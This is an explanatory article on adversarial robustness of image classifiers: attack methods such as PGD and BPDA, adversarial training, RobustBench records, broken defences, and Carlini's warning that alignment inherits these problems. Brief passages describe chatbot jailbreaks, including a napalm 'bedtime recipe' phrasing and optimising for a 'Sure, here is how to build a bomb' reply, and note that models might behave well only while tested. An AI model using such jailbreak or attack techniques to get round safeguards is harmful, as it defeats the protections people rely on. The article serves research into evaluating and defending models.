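# What slow progress on adversarial robustness says about forecasting when alignment problems will be solved

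## What is adversarial robustness, and why compare it with alignment?

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine learning model to keep giving correct outputs when somebody deliberately alters its inputs to make it fail. Most research on it concerns image classifiers, programs that name the object in a picture. Since 2013 researchers have tried to build classifiers that resist very small alterations, and for much of that time they have measured their progress on the same few tests. Some of them now cite the slow progress as a warning for AI alignment, the field that works on making AI systems behave as people intend. Alignment has few solved problems of its own to help forecasters estimate how long the open ones will take, so they look to robustness for evidence.

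### One altered photograph

Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher who has broken many published defences, introduces the problem in his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* with a photograph of a tabby cat. A leading classifier labels it "tabby cat" with 88% confidence. He then shows a second version that a person can hardly tell from the original, and the same classifier labels it "guacamole" with 99% confidence. The second picture is an adversarial example, which is an input slightly changed on purpose to make a model get it wrong.

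The term "adversarial example" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took an image that a network classified correctly, picked a wrong label, and searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would produce that label. They found such a change for every network they studied and every image they tried. In one column of altered images in the paper, every image was classified as "ostrich". Goodfellow, who co-wrote the paper and coined the term, said in his 2018 lecture *Defense Against the Dark Arts* that Battista Biggio and colleagues had published similar attacks slightly earlier in 2013.

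Random noise harms a classifier much less than deliberate changes do. When Szegedy and colleagues added so much noise to handwritten digits that a person could hardly read them, the classifier still got 51% right. Deliberate changes about a sixteenth as strong reduced its accuracy to zero. Digits altered to cause errors in one network also caused errors in others, at rates from 2% to 87% depending on the pair of networks.

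Finding such a change uses the same method as training. Training computes a loss, which measures how wrong the network's answer is, and repeatedly adjusts each of the network's many weights, the numbers it computes with, in the direction that lowers the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels in the direction that raises the loss.

### The rules of the test

If an attacker could replace a photograph of a cat with one of guacamole, no classifier could be expected to keep answering "cat", so a claim of robustness needs to limit the attacker. A threat model sets these limits by stating what the attacker may change and what the attacker knows. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) add the attacker's goal, because a malware writer, for example, gains only if a detector classifies the malware as harmless. They also follow Kerckhoffs'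 principle from cryptography and assume that the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. An attack designed with that knowledge is called an adaptive attack, and they consider tests without one nearly worthless.

It also matters whether the attacker or the defender goes first. Goodfellow observes that if the attacker has to commit to a method first, the defender can train on the resulting images and usually wins. In robustness research the defender has to go first, and he gives this as the main reason the topic remained unsolved.

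Most of the scores come from CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour images in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks, with 10,000 of the images reserved for testing (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). Each image measures 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so a computer stores it as a list of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. Under the standard threat model, written ℓ∞ 8/255, the attacker can change each number by at most 8, so a value of 120 may become anything from 112 to 128. (The symbol ℓ∞, read "ell-infinity", means that the limit applies to the largest single change.) Even if only whole-number changes are allowed, a single image has up to 17<sup>3072</sup> possible versions, a number with almost 3,800 digits and far too many to check one by one.

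Goodfellow calls this a toy game that is useful for basic research but unlike most real attacks. It is practical because a picture of a cat still shows a cat after such a small change, so the original label still applies and nobody has to check the altered picture. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues defend the game by arguing that a model that fails at it will almost certainly also fail under more realistic conditions.

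Researchers report three accuracy figures for a classifier. Suppose it correctly labels 9,000 of 10,000 unaltered test images, so its clean accuracy is 90%. An attack then finds alterations that change the label for 2,000 of those 9,000, which leaves a robust accuracy of 70% under that attack. For 4,000 of the 9,000, a proof shows that no allowed alteration changes the label, so the certified accuracy is 40%. Neither the attack nor the proof settles the remaining 3,000, so the true share of images that withstand every allowed alteration is between 40% and 70%. Researchers can narrow that range with better attacks, which lower the upper bound, or better proofs, which raise the lower bound.

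Closing that gap exactly is computationally intractable in general, as Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) point out in *RobustBench*. They therefore set up a public leaderboard, also called RobustBench, that ranks models mainly by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed series of four attacks, each run on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. *VanillaBench* (2026) describes RobustBench as the most widely used benchmark of its kind, and measures how much clean accuracy robust models still lose. On the proof side, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, call their figures "approximate" certified accuracy because their certificates hold with high probability, not with certainty.

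The defender's whole task fits on one line, a slightly simplified version of the formula that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used:

$$\min_{w}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L(w,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. $x$ is an image, $y$ is its correct label, and $\delta$ is an alteration from the set $\Delta$ of allowed ones. $L$ is the loss when a network with weights $w$ receives the altered image $x+\delta$. The inner "max" represents the attacker, who chooses the allowed alteration that does the most harm. $\mathbb{E}$ averages that worst loss over all images and their labels, and the outer "min" represents the defender, who chooses the weights that make the average as small as possible. The formula describes adversarial training, in which a model learns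 from attacked versions of its training data; without the inner "max", it would describe ordinary training.

Mądry and colleagues note that if the defender could drive this quantity to nearly zero, the model would be perfectly robust to every attack in $\Delta$. But for a large network, nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly. They approximate it by repeatedly taking a small step that raises the loss, then moving the result back into the allowed range if it falls outside. A model trained this way resists the worst alterations the search found, but there may be worse ones that it missed.

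Ordinary testing also reveals little about robustness because of the "max". Carlini, Athalye and colleagues imagine a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure, but an attacker who searches for it may find it directly.

### Alignment, and what "solved" means

Definitions of alignment vary. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines it as "ensuring that AI behaves as intended", because scientists do not yet know what coherent goals or values, if any, today's systems have. It describes robustness as continuing to behave as intended under a broad range of circumstances, including hostile inputs. The two fields overlap under these definitions.

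An alignment subproblem is an open technical question within that larger task. One is how people can oversee a model whose work they cannot check, such as a very long proof or a million lines of code. Another is how to make a chatbot refuse dangerous requests however the user phrases them. A phrasing that gets past the refusal is called a jailbreak. A third is how to tell whether a model behaves well all the time or only while someone is testing it.

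When any of these problems will be solved depends on what "solved" means. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes on AI risk, begins his essay *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* by distinguishing between avoiding the problem, handling it, solving it and solving it completely. These distinctions concern alignment as a whole, but three other senses of "solved" matter more for a single technical problem.

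A problem is solved on the benchmark when scores on an agreed test reach their ceiling. For CIFAR-10, that would mean robust accuracy about as high as the best achievable clean accuracy. A model with that score could still be vulnerable to an attack that nobody has thought of.

Adversarial robustness is solved by guarantee when a proof rules out failure for every input that the threat model allows. The proof doesn't cover inputs outside the threat model. Goodfellow pointed out in 2018 that all existing certificates (proofs of this kind) applied to only one way of measuring the size of a change to an input.

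A problem is solved in use when failures still happen but are rare or minor enough that people rely on the system anyway. Email users, for example, rely on spam filters that sometimes fail. Whether a problem is solved in this sense depends on who is attacking and how often. Goodfellow illustrates this with a defence that raised accuracy on attacked photographs but lowered it on clean ones. By his calculation, the defence reduced total mistakes only if at least about 7.1% of incoming images were adversarial.

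A subproblem can reach these states years apart, or reach one and never the others, so we can't score a forecast of when it will be solved unless the forecaster specifies which state counts as solved.

A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar to the one at hand. The base rate is how often, or how soon, an outcome occurred within that class. Suppose a family wants to know how long a new kitchen will take. The builder estimates six weeks, but fifteen of the last twenty kitchens the builder fitted ran late. Those twenty kitchens are the reference class, and the base rate of late jobs is fifteen in twenty. The forecast can change with the choice of class. If the family also wants to remove a wall, perhaps only three of the twenty kitchens resemble theirs, and three cases are limited evidence. Adversarial robustness, taken by itself, gives someone forecasting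 alignment only one past case.

### Carlini's warning

Carlini gave his talk to alignment researchers about ten years after the Szegedy paper and called it a cautionary tale.

1. Alignment researchers can easily make a model look aligned. GPT-4, asked how to end all humans, declines to help. But people keep finding ways to put a forbidden question that get an answer, for instance by claiming that their mother used to read them a recipe for napalm at bedtime. What the researchers want is good behaviour in the worst case, and the image researchers wanted the same.

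2. The image problem was about as simple as a worst-case problem gets. The goal is to give the altered picture its original label, and any five-year-old can do it. Checking a defence should be simple too, since an attacker only has to follow the gradient: "If you can train your model, you can attack your model." Ordinary software offers no such slope to follow, and people have to hunt for its bugs one at a time.

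3. The field tried hard. Carlini counts over nine thousand papers in ten years. His running list of papers on adversarial examples stopped updating in September 2025, and a group in Japan has continued it with an automatic classifier trained on the 13,697 original entries, as Waseda University's *New pages* explains. By 1 September 2026 Waseda University had added 2,806 more, for a total of 16,503. The recent additions range far beyond small pictures, to malware detectors, robots and chatbots.

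4. Progress was slight, at the bottom of the field and at the top. For the bottom, Carlini demonstrates on a defence from a leading security conference that same year. Under its authors' own attack the model's accuracy went up, from 92% to about 100%. He changed one character of the code, so that the attack stepped in the opposite direction, and accuracy fell to 5%. For the top, he plots the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 over time, which flattened after 2020 far below the line he had once been tempted to extend. He allows that the field may have set itself too hard a problem by giving the attacker full access to the model.

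5. Alignment is harder to state. No mathematical function returns 1 whenever a model explains how to build a bomb and 0 otherwise, and an automated search would need something smoother still. Researchers get by with stand-ins, such as raising the probability that a reply begins with "Sure, here is how to build a bomb". If a search of that kind fails, some other wording may yet succeed. Text also comes in separate words and not in continuous pixel values, so the usual gradient methods no longer apply directly.

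6. Alignment is harder to check. Given a defence for image classifiers, Carlini says that he can tell within two days whether it works. He doubts that anyone in the world can do so for a language model. When a questioner suggests that text might be easier to defend, because it offers far fewer possible inputs than an image, he agrees that it might, and replies that nobody would be able to confirm the success.

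This argument applies even if nobody is attacking the model. Carlini uses the attacker to estimate the worst case, reasoning that if someone trying to make a model deceive its user can't do it, the model won't do it by chance.

The conclusion follows by reasoning from the easier case to the harder one. In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), including Carlini, make this argument about the security of language models. They say that a field that cannot make progress on "carefully scoped, formal problems" has little hope with broader, fuzzier ones. In the talk, Carlini urges alignment researchers to choose problems that do not contain the adversarial example problem, because otherwise "you're going to lose". He thinks there are many ways to choose well. He gives no probabilities, and his only time scale is a loose ten years, so anyone who wants to turn his warning into a forecast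 has to supply the reference class.

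## How far has measured robustness moved since 2014?

An ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier gets about 95% of clean test images right, but none once an attacker can change each pixel value by up to 8 on the 0–255 scale. The best defended classifier on RobustBench gets 73.71% right under that attack. Almost all of that improvement came from one method, adversarial training, which Mądry and colleagues gave its lasting form in 2017.

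### Finding an attack and training on it

Goodfellow and two co-authors published the simplest attack of this kind, the fast gradient sign method, in 2014. For each of the 3,072 numbers in an image, the attacker works out whether raising or lowering it would increase the network's loss. The attacker then moves every number by the full 8 in the direction that increases the loss, in one step. The weakness is that the calculation describes the loss only very close to the original image, so the best direction may have changed once every number has moved by 8.

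Projected gradient descent (PGD), the attack that Mądry and colleagues used, recomputes the direction along the way:

1. Start from the picture, usually with a small random change already added.
2. Compute the gradient, which gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest.
3. Move each number a small step in that direction, for example by 2.
4. If a number is now more than 8 away from its original value, put it back at the edge of the allowed range. This is the "projection".
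5. Repeat from step 2, typically between 5 and 100 times.

As a formula, one round is

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(w, x_t, y))\big)$$

Here $x_t$ is the picture after $t$ rounds, $\alpha$ is the step size and $\nabla_x L$ is the gradient. "Sign" keeps only the plus or minus of each number, and $\Pi$ returns values to the allowed range. With a step size of 2, a pixel value that starts at 120 goes to 122, 124, 126 and 128 if the loss keeps rising with it. A fifth step would take it to 130, so $\Pi$ returns it to 128. If the sign flips at 124 because the other pixels have changed, the value goes back down, which can't happen with a single jump of 8.

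Adversarial training runs this attack inside the training loop. The programmer takes a batch of training pictures, attacks each one against the current network, and adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked versions. The next batch needs fresh attacks because the weights have changed. *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (Mo et al., 2022), for example, used five steps of 2/255 within a limit of 4/255 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Each attack step takes nearly as much computation as an ordinary training step, so training with a ten-step attack takes close to ten times as much computation as ordinary training.

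Researchers first tried single-step adversarial training, which takes less computation. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) applied it to ImageNet and found that it protected networks against single-step attacks. Some networks even did better on attacked images than on clean ones, because the attack used the true label to compute its changes and the networks had learned to infer the label from them. Single-step training can also fail completely against stronger attacks. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), a network trained this way with perturbations limited to 12/255 had a clean accuracy of about 80% and a robust accuracy of 0%. Real progress on robustness therefore starts in 2017 rather than 2014.

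The best-known variant of adversarial training is TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2019. It splits the loss into two parts:

$$L(w,x,y) + \beta\,\max_{\delta\in\Delta} D\big(f(x),\, f(x+\delta)\big)$$

The first part is the ordinary loss on the clean picture. In the second, $f$ is the network's output, $D$ measures how far two outputs differ, and the attacker looks for the allowed alteration that changes the output most, regardless of the correct label. $\beta$ sets the weight given to robustness relative to clean accuracy. TRADES scored nine points higher than Mądry's model on attacked images and about two points lower on clean ones. The split loss may not account for all of the improvement. In 2020 Rice, Wong and Kolter slightly exceeded the TRADES score with plain adversarial training, mainly by stopping before the network overfitted to its training pictures, though their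 network was also twice as wide.

### Why older scores are not comparable

Until 2020, researchers who proposed a defence usually also chose the attack used to test it. If they gave PGD too few steps or a badly chosen step size, the attack failed and the defence looked strong. Croce and Hein replaced these choices with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that need no tuning.

Two of the four attacks are versions of PGD that shorten their steps when the loss stops rising. One increases the ordinary training loss, which becomes almost flat when a network is very confident. The other increases a loss based on the gaps between the network's highest class scores, which remains useful in that situation. The third attack searches for the smallest change that makes the network put the picture in another class. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random square patches of colour and keeps those that help,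 without using gradients.

*AUTO-ART*, a review of robustness testing (Talluri, 2026), reports that Croce and Hein re-tested more than 50 defended models and measured lower robust accuracy than first claimed in all but one case, often by more than ten points. The size of the drop varies, so old scores can't be corrected by a fixed amount. Rice, Wong and Kolter reported 58% for a model that scores 53.42% under AutoAttack. One of the models in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* drops from 51.31% under a 50-step PGD attack to 42.43%.

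Running PGD for longer doesn't solve this. Going from 20 steps to 100 lowered the score of one ImageNet model that Mo and colleagues trained only from 37.96% to 37.52%, while AutoAttack lowered it to 34.62%.

AutoAttack can also miss adversarial examples. Talluri mentions a later attack that did better on 16 of 20 defended models. Croce and colleagues therefore welcome adaptive attacks from outsiders. They also restrict the leaderboard to defences that give an attacker usable gradients, involve no randomness and run no optimisation loop of their own, because defences that break these rules often make attacks harder to carry out without making the model more robust.

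### What produced the gains

The largest single gain came from more photographs. In 2019 Carmon and colleagues added unlabelled photographs from elsewhere to CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, used an ordinary classifier to predict their labels, and reached 59.53%. In October 2020 Gowal and colleagues trained the same network design, WideResNet-70-16, with and without extra photographs. RobustBench lists 65.87% with them, almost nine points more than the 57.14% without. A smaller network from the same paper, WideResNet-28-10, reached 62.76% with extra photographs, about three points less than the larger one.

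Researchers then trained image generators on the original 50,000 pictures and used them to produce millions of synthetic ones, which RobustBench does not count as extra data. With 100 million of these, Gowal and colleagues reached 66.10% in 2021. Zekai Wang and colleagues reached 70.69% in 2023 with the same network design and half as many images, mainly because they had a better generator. Later that year Peng and colleagues kept the number of synthetic images at 50 million, redesigned the network, and gained another 0.38 points.

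Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues set the current record in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), where their largest network reached 73.71%. They used formulas fitted to earlier training runs to choose the network size and the amount of data for a given computing budget. With the same budget as Zekai Wang's model, they trained a network with 79 million weights instead of 267 million and scored about one point higher, which showed that earlier researchers had used computation inefficiently.

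MeanSparse, also from 2024, adds a filter to an existing trained network. When a value inside the network is close to its average, the filter replaces it with the average, which removes many small disturbances before they build up.

The table gives RobustBench figures, in percent, for these models on CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255. "Best known" is the lowest accuracy recorded for the model under any attack, including AutoAttack.

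| Date | Model | Network | Added images | Clean | AutoAttack | Best known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | Ordinary training | WideResNet-28-10 | none | 94.78 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| June 2017 | Mądry | WideResNet-34-10 | none | 87.14 | 44.04 | 44.04 |
| 2019 | TRADES | WideResNet-34-10 | none | 84.92 | 53.08 | 53.08 |
| 2019 | Carmon | WideResNet-28-10 | real | 89.69 | 59.53 | 59.53 |
| Oct. 2020 | Gowal | WideResNet-70-16 | real | 91.10 | 65.88 | 65.87 |
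| Feb. 2023 | Zekai Wang | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million synthetic | 93.25 | 70.69 | 70.69 |
| 2023 | Peng | redesigned WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million synthetic | 93.27 | 71.07 | 71.07 |
| April 2024 | Bartoldson | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million synthetic | 93.68 | 73.71 | 73.71 |
| June 2024 | MeanSparse | Bartoldson's, with filter | as Bartoldson | 93.60 | 75.28 | 73.10 |

(TRADES trained with a very slightly smaller limit, about 7.9/255.)

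Since 2020, new training methods have added only about one percentage point to the best result achieved with just the original 50,000 images and no added real or synthetic ones. Gowal's 57.14% was close to the best such result in October 2020, and the best on the leaderboard now is 58.09%, from a 2024 paper. The rest of the rise since 2020 depended on added images and on networks large enough to use them.

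### Which model leads?

*VanillaBench*, from July 2026, and RobustBench rank the same 98 defended models but put different ones first. *VanillaBench* sorts them by accuracy under AutoAttack, which puts MeanSparse first with 75.28%. RobustBench sorts them by the best known accuracy, which puts Bartoldson's model first with 73.71%.

For most models near the top, this makes little or no difference. Gowal's 2020 model, for example, has lost only 0.01 points to attacks other than AutoAttack, but MeanSparse has lost more than two. Its filter flattens small variations, which also hides from the attacker how a small change to the picture would affect the output. An adaptive attacker can get around this by computing the gradient as if the filter were a smooth function, a technique called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Under such an attack, MeanSparse's accuracy is 73.10%, which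 is lower than Bartoldson's network scores without the filter.

The same thing happened in two other cases. On Peng's network, the filter appeared to raise robust accuracy from 71.07% to 72.08%, but an adaptive attack lowered it to 68.94%. On CIFAR-100, a version of the benchmark with 100 classes, RobustBench first recorded a rise from about 42.7% to 44.78% when the filter was added to Zekai Wang's network, but an adaptive attack lowered the score to 42.25%. The filter's gain disappeared in all three cases, so 73.71% is the better figure for the record.

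One later result is nominally higher than both. In *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, Kai Wang (2026) changed the last stage of existing robust networks. That stage normally multiplies a picture's features by a set of weights for each class. Wang's version picks the class whose typical features are nearest to the picture's. This change raised the robust accuracy of Bartoldson's network from 74.1% to 76.4% and lowered its clean accuracy from 93.7% to 91.9%. Bartoldson's network is the strongest starting model in Wang's CIFAR-10 comparison because the comparison leaves out MeanSparse.

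It is too early to call 76.4% the record. The typical features depend partly on the network's predictions for the other pictures in the same batch. Those predictions can switch abruptly, which obstructs gradient attacks much as it did when MeanSparse looked more robust than it was. Kai Wang acknowledges the problem, and found that an early version relying on the batch alone had no real robustness. He designed attacks to test the final version, including some on smoother stand-ins for the network. But his scale differs slightly from the leaderboard's, with the unmodified network scoring 74.1% on his and 73.71% on the leaderboard's, and RobustBench has no entry for his method.

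RobustBench may also be out of date. In April 2026, its CIFAR-10 list contained no model dated after 2024. As of September 2025, Croce and colleagues had last changed its code on 31 March. There may be no new record because nobody has beaten the old one, or because nobody has submitted a model that does.

### Harder pictures and the price in clean accuracy

CIFAR-100 has small images like those in CIFAR-10, but ten times as many classes and only 600 images per class. The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 is 42.66%, reached in 2023, up from 36.88% in October 2020.

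ImageNet's photographs are much larger, and the usual perturbation limit is 4/255. In the model list that Croce and colleagues maintain, the best score was 29.22% in October 2019 and 47.60% in September 2022. It rose to 59.56% in February 2023 with a larger network, and has since risen only to 59.68%. That twelve-point gain in five months came well after progress on CIFAR-10 had slowed, so the CIFAR-10 curve does not describe the whole field.

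Robust networks also make more mistakes than ordinary ones when nobody attacks them. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier gets 99.50% of test images right, and *VanillaBench* reports that the average robust model scores 12.01 points lower. Part of this gap is due to many robust models using older or weaker designs. Robust models average 7.59 points below ordinarily trained versions of the same network, or of a similar one where no exact match exists.

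The best robust models lose less, but the loss grows on harder datasets. The ten most robust models on each benchmark trail the best ordinary classifier by these amounts:

| Benchmark | Average loss in clean accuracy |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5.85 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 21.21 points |
| ImageNet | 13.06 points |

Some researchers recover part of the lost clean accuracy by combining a robust network with an ordinary one. MixedNUTS, a 2024 system of this kind, has 95.19% clean accuracy and 69.71% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

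A high score is also weak evidence of robustness to other kinds of alteration. Croce and colleagues tested several models on CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary network classified 74.4% correctly, and Carmon's robust one 31.1%. Adversarial training does help on average, though, across many kinds of image damage. Talluri describes a test of 16 models against nine attacks at 20 strengths. When the attacker could choose the worst attack for each model, accuracy fell below random guessing.

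### Stalled or slow?

Mądry's model was 43 percentage points less accurate under attack than on clean inputs, while the gap for Bartoldson's is 20 points. Researchers more than halved this gap in about seven years while also improving clean accuracy.

Most of the progress came early. Between June 2017 and October 2020 the record rose by 21.8 points, or about 6.5 points a year. From then until April 2024 it rose by 7.8, a little over 2 points a year. The later gains came in steps. The record was flat for much of 2021 and 2022, then rose three points in the 14 months between Zekai Wang's model and Bartoldson's. At the end of 2022, an observer could reasonably have concluded that progress had stalled, but would have had to retract that a few months later.

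The effort behind these gains is harder to measure. In the leaderboard's early years, Croce and colleagues estimated that the literature contained more than 3,000 papers. By September 2025, Carlini's list had more than four times that many, and the record had risen by about eight points since Gowal's model. New papers are now appearing faster. Waseda University has added about 240 a month to the list, compared with an average of fewer than 100 a month between 2013 and 2025.

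But most of these papers weren't meant to raise the CIFAR-10 score. Many describe attacks, and many of the recent ones concern chatbots or robots. Waseda University's automatic classifier also accepts any paper that it rates at least 40% likely to belong, so some may hardly concern adversarial examples. A forecaster can use the number of papers to gauge attention to the wider subject, but not to estimate how many years of work went into each additional point on this benchmark.

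Data and computation are a more direct measure of what the later points required. Mądry and colleagues used 50,000 training pictures. Bartoldson and colleagues added 300 million synthetic ones, six thousand times as many, and trained a far larger network.

Measured robustness improved slowly up to 2024. Progress stalled only on the narrower task of learning robustness from the original 50,000 pictures, where the best score has risen by about a point since 2020. The pace since 2024 is unclear because the leaderboard has no newer entries and the one higher score published rests on the researcher's own test.

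## Why did so many announced defences fail?

Adversarial training produced almost all of the measured progress, but researchers have announced many other defences, often with better scores. When outside experts re-tested some of these, they usually found little or no added robustness. The developers had attacked their own models, seen the attacks fail, and concluded that the models were robust. In most cases the defence had only disrupted the attacker's search for inputs that cause errors, and a better search still found such inputs.

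### Blocking the search without removing the errors

PGD and similar attacks rely on the gradient to find adversarial examples. Gradient masking occurs when a defence makes the gradient useless but does not remove the adversarial examples.

Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 10 before the network receives it. A pixel with the value 122 becomes 120. To compute the gradient, the attacker's program works out how a tiny increase in the pixel's value would change the output. But 122.01 also rounds to 120, so the gradient is zero. The same is true of the other pixels, so PGD never moves and the model looks perfectly robust even though it is still vulnerable. The attacker may raise a pixel by up to 8. Raising this one by 4, to 126, makes it round to 130, so the network receives a change of 10.

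The attacker gets past the rounding with BPDA, the technique that exposed the weakness of the MeanSparse filter. Here, the attacker leaves the rounding out when computing the direction. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) introduced BPDA along with remedies for two other causes of masking. If a defence alters pictures at random, the gradient differs each time, so the attacker averages it over many random draws. If a defence runs a long loop of computation, the gradient can shrink to almost nothing or grow out of control, so the attacker reformulates the problem to avoid the loop. Masking can occur even without a step like rounding, and *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes a strong case in models that have a gradient at every step.

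Some results are impossible if the attack is working properly. An attacker who can change the picture without limit should always succeed, and an attacker who sees the whole network should do at least as well as one who doesn't. Athalye and colleagues found that the published results for thermometer encoding, a defence that turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, broke the second rule. The original paper's attack, which had full access to the network, left it 80% accurate, while pictures altered to fool a different network reduced its accuracy to 67%.

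### The re-tests up to 2020

One of the first prominent failures was defensive distillation, which trains a network on another network's class probabilities instead of plain labels. This made the network so confident that the gradients many attacks rely on almost vanished. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner got around this by basing their attack on the raw class scores, before the network converts them into probabilities. In 2017 they also defeated ten methods for detecting adversarial examples.

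The 2018 re-test was more systematic. Athalye and colleagues took all nine papers at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, that claimed robustness against an attacker with full knowledge of the model and offered no proof. Seven relied on masked gradients. (The authors of one of these had proposed it only as a way to study adversarial examples.) The new attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partly. These are some of the results, in percent:

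| Defence | Images | Accuracy in the authors' test | Accuracy in the re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50 | 0 |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80 | 30 |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8 | 0 |
| PixelDefend, which "cleans" pictures with an image generator | CIFAR-10 | 46 | 9 |

The claims of the other two papers held up, and both used adversarial training. The network built by Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy. The other paper claimed only 16%, against an attacker with about half the usual limit. Adding thermometer encoding to adversarial training made the network less robust than adversarial training alone, because the network had trained against a weak attack.

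In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) estimate that the share of defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Yet they defeated all thirteen defences they selected from leading conferences, and most of these turned out to add no robustness.

A common mistake was to reuse an adaptive attack that had defeated an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Other authors used attacks that maximised a quantity that could rise without the network making a mistake, so even a perfect search might have failed to fool the network. Tramèr and colleagues broke the defences with existing techniques, and their attacks were simpler than the ones the authors had tried. They wrote to all the authors before publishing. One team did not reply, and the others acknowledged that the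 attacks worked.

### What improved, and what didn't

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, the 2019 guidelines by Carlini and colleagues, gave the most detailed advice on testing. Under the guidelines, authors who have finished a defence should try as hard as they can to defeat it. They should work out why existing attacks fail and design new ones accordingly, because an attack's default settings suit only the defences its designers had in mind. The guidelines also require critics to stay within the limits that the defence's authors set, since an attack outside those limits does not refute the claim.

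Authors also became more open with their code. Four of the nine defences re-tested in 2018 had complete public code, while all thirteen teams in 2020 published theirs or supplied it on request. From 2020, everyone could use AutoAttack as a common minimum test.

Flawed papers continued to appear after evaluation methods improved. In a 2022 talk, *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, Carlini said that the field had become very good at evaluating defences "if you try hard", yet kept publishing ones that undergraduates could break. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) found that many tests still used unverified attack code or gave different attacks unequal amounts of computation. Rando and colleagues see overestimates of robustness in work on language models as well.

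Carlini (2020), in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, gives three explanations. Testing a defence properly is difficult, especially without a background in security. Each big conference was receiving 50 to 100 defence papers, too many for the few reviewers who could judge them. Researchers also have little incentive to test their own defences thoroughly, because someone who spends six months on a defence and then breaks it has nothing to publish. He adds that reviewers tended to reject papers with modest claims, which favoured papers that overstated their results.

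### Sabre

In *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, Carlini describes in detail a failure like the one he demonstrated in his talk to alignment researchers. The defence, Sabre, had passed peer review at a top computer security conference.

The paper's published results already included an impossible figure. It reported more than 60% accuracy on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in ten classes, against an attacker who could change each pixel by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). That attacker can turn every picture into the same plain grey, so the classifier has to give the same answer every time and can be right only about one time in ten.

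Sabre also appeared to be more accurate under attack (94%) than without one (83%). Its authors replied that Sabre removes noise from the pictures. Carlini answered that, in that case, leaving the pictures unchanged would reduce accuracy more than the attack they tested it with, so that attack must be very weak.

The cause was a bug in the authors' own attack, which used BPDA on a step that didn't need it and so got bad gradients. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) reports that accuracy fell to 0% after Carlini corrected that one line. The authors replied that their released code was incomplete, and supplied a version with a component that was missing from their paper. They said they had left it out because space was limited and it wasn't fundamental to the method. The test in this version lacked BPDA where it was needed, and changing one line defeated the defence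 again. In late May 2024 they sent a third version with much larger changes, and Carlini defeated it by disabling one line.

### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

A more promising defence appeared in August 2024 in *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024). Inspired by the small, constant movements of the human eye, it gives a network several copies of a picture at once, at different resolutions and with random noise and shifts. The network's intermediate layers also classify the picture, because an attack that changes the final layer's classification from dog to car often doesn't change the classification in earlier layers. A voting rule combines these classifications so that no single layer can decide the result.

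"Ensemble Everything Everywhere" reported robust accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 without any adversarial training. With a little adversarial training, the figures rose to 78% and 51%, which would have been records. When an attacker could change a picture without limit, the picture began to look like the attacker's target class to people too, which suggested that the network was using the same features as a person.

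Stanislav Fort considers adversarial robustness a small version of the alignment problem, and gave a lecture with nearly that title. People can recognise a cat but can't write down how they do it, so they teach a machine by example. The machine's answers then match theirs in almost all cases, and an attacker finds the exceptions. He thinks teaching a machine human values has the same difficulty, and that vision is the easier place to start.

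In November 2024 a team including Carlini reported that the defence had almost no robustness. Fort checked their code and found a bug, which he describes in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025). The attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and the limit of 8 applied to the change from the previous round's picture instead of the change from the original, so the total change could reach 160. The team admitted the mistake, and Florian Tramèr, its senior member, apologised publicly.

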